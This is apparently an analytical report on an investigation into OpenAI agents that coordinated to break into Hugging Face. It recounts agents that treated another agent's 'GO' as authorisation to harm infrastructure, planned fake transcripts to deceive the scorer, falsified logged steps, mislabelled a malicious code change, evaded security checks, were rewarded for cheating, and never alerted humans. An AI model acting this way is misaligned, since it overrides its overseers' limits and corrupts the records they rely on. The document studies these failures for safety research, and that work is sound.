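In another case from OpenAI, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, calling the message an authorisation. It may have come to believe that it now had permission, or it may have been looking for an excuse, and its words are consistent with either explanation.

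Agents also intended to deceive at least the scorer. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and one proposed writing a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. Agents also wrote frequently about getting round automated security checks. They seldom wrote about deceiving people, although one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

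That doesn't rule out a wish to deceive people. The searches for deception relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an early one missed that nearly a hundred agents had falsified steps in their transcripts. The failure of such searches to find a rarer motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive was absent.

### A trained habit of collaborating

Another explanation is that the agents had learned to work together and did so whenever they could. OpenAI trains its models to share out work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes that this training generalised to unofficial channels. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, two months before the attack. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a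 software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded.

This explanation is mostly compatible with the one about belief. Evolution explains why foxes hunt, and a fox's belief about where the food is explains why it digs in a certain place. Similarly, training may explain why the agents were inclined to cooperate and cheat, while their belief about the scorer explains what they cooperated on. A habit of collaborating would not lead an agent to avoid looking at its own flag.

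The habit may better explain why so many agents joined the attack so quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often took up a role on the board without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. One reasoned, in paraphrase, that it urgently needed to join the current team. The hint experiments suggest that a model may leave simple influences out of its reasoning, and seeing everyone else join in is one such influence. The count of 21 agents that mentioned helping others could therefore be too low. Some agents may have joined because others had, and then given the scorer as their reason. This is less likely for the research on how to fool the scorer, because long, complicated plans are hard to carry out without writing them down.

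Whether an agent used the board apparently depended heavily on its task, which the habit alone would not explain. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is consistent with agents turning to the board because they were stuck. But an agent that solves its task also stops sooner, so it has less time to find the board, and OpenAI found that participation could rise with the amount of reasoning an agent did. Comparing agents on easy and impossible tasks after the same amount of work would help to separate the two effects.

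### How far to trust the record

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. OpenAI's early selection contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack, but the final set was nearly complete. The investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified steps, in which the recorded command or result was not the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious, small-scale tests of falsification, but they can't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is consistent with the falsified steps in the transcripts only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

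The falsified steps were actions and results, not reasoning. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their own chain of thought found none, and one agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to read its reasoning has less motive to fake it. Its reasoning could still misdescribe what caused its actions without any intent to mislead, as happened when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59. Investigators also can't check the reasoning against recorded actions that are false.

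Nobody could read so much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, its account of the misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators also couldn't rule out that it misled them deliberately, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. Even if it didn't, its tendency to adopt the agent's perspective might make an impulsive action look carefully reasoned. That would distort the table of motives in particular, which the investigators didn't have time to check closely.

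Readers have even less evidence. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They also marked some phrases whose meaning they weren't sure of. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

Other critics deny that the investigation was independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed to only seven questions, and could remove any non-public information. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its model, and it will decide whether to invite them after another incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

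The critics are right about the terms, but the terms limited what the investigators could ask more than they influenced the conclusions. OpenAI's technical report presents the agents as looking up solutions, which is a familiar kind of cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been working out how to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI let them publish this even though it is less comfortable for the company. The terms did prevent them from investigating how training had produced the behaviour, so they could not test the explanation that it was a habit.

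### Tests that could settle the motive

The most serious gap is that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the internal model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written, but could not find out what the agents would have done with different beliefs.

If investigators could run the model in a secure copy of the test, they could restart an agent from just before it joined the attack and add a statement that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agent was acting on the false belief, it should submit its flag and stop. Because any new message might distract an agent, they would also need a control run with an irrelevant statement of similar length. In other runs, they could leave the false belief uncorrected and remove the messages from other agents. An agent that joined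 mainly because others had should then lose interest in Hugging Face, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should keep looking for a way in.

They could have tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to them. But only a small minority of the agents ran on it, and its motives may have differed from those of the internal model. OpenAI has kept the internal model's weights in restricted storage, so an experiment on that model is still possible.

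OpenAI carried out one relevant intervention. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that giving the model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, but the result doesn't identify the motive, because the change could have altered what the model believed about the scorer, what its goal was, or which actions it considered acceptable.

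OpenAI's terms excluded the three further questions that METR had earlier proposed for an investigation of this kind: whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The first two are directly relevant to motive. An agent that would only read a company's files has a different aim, or different limits on how it pursues that aim, from one that would also destroy them.

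Investigators would also learn more if they started sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now examines its agents' chains of thought much more closely during training. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Researchers could then have paused a few agents, told them how the scorer really worked, and watched what they did next.
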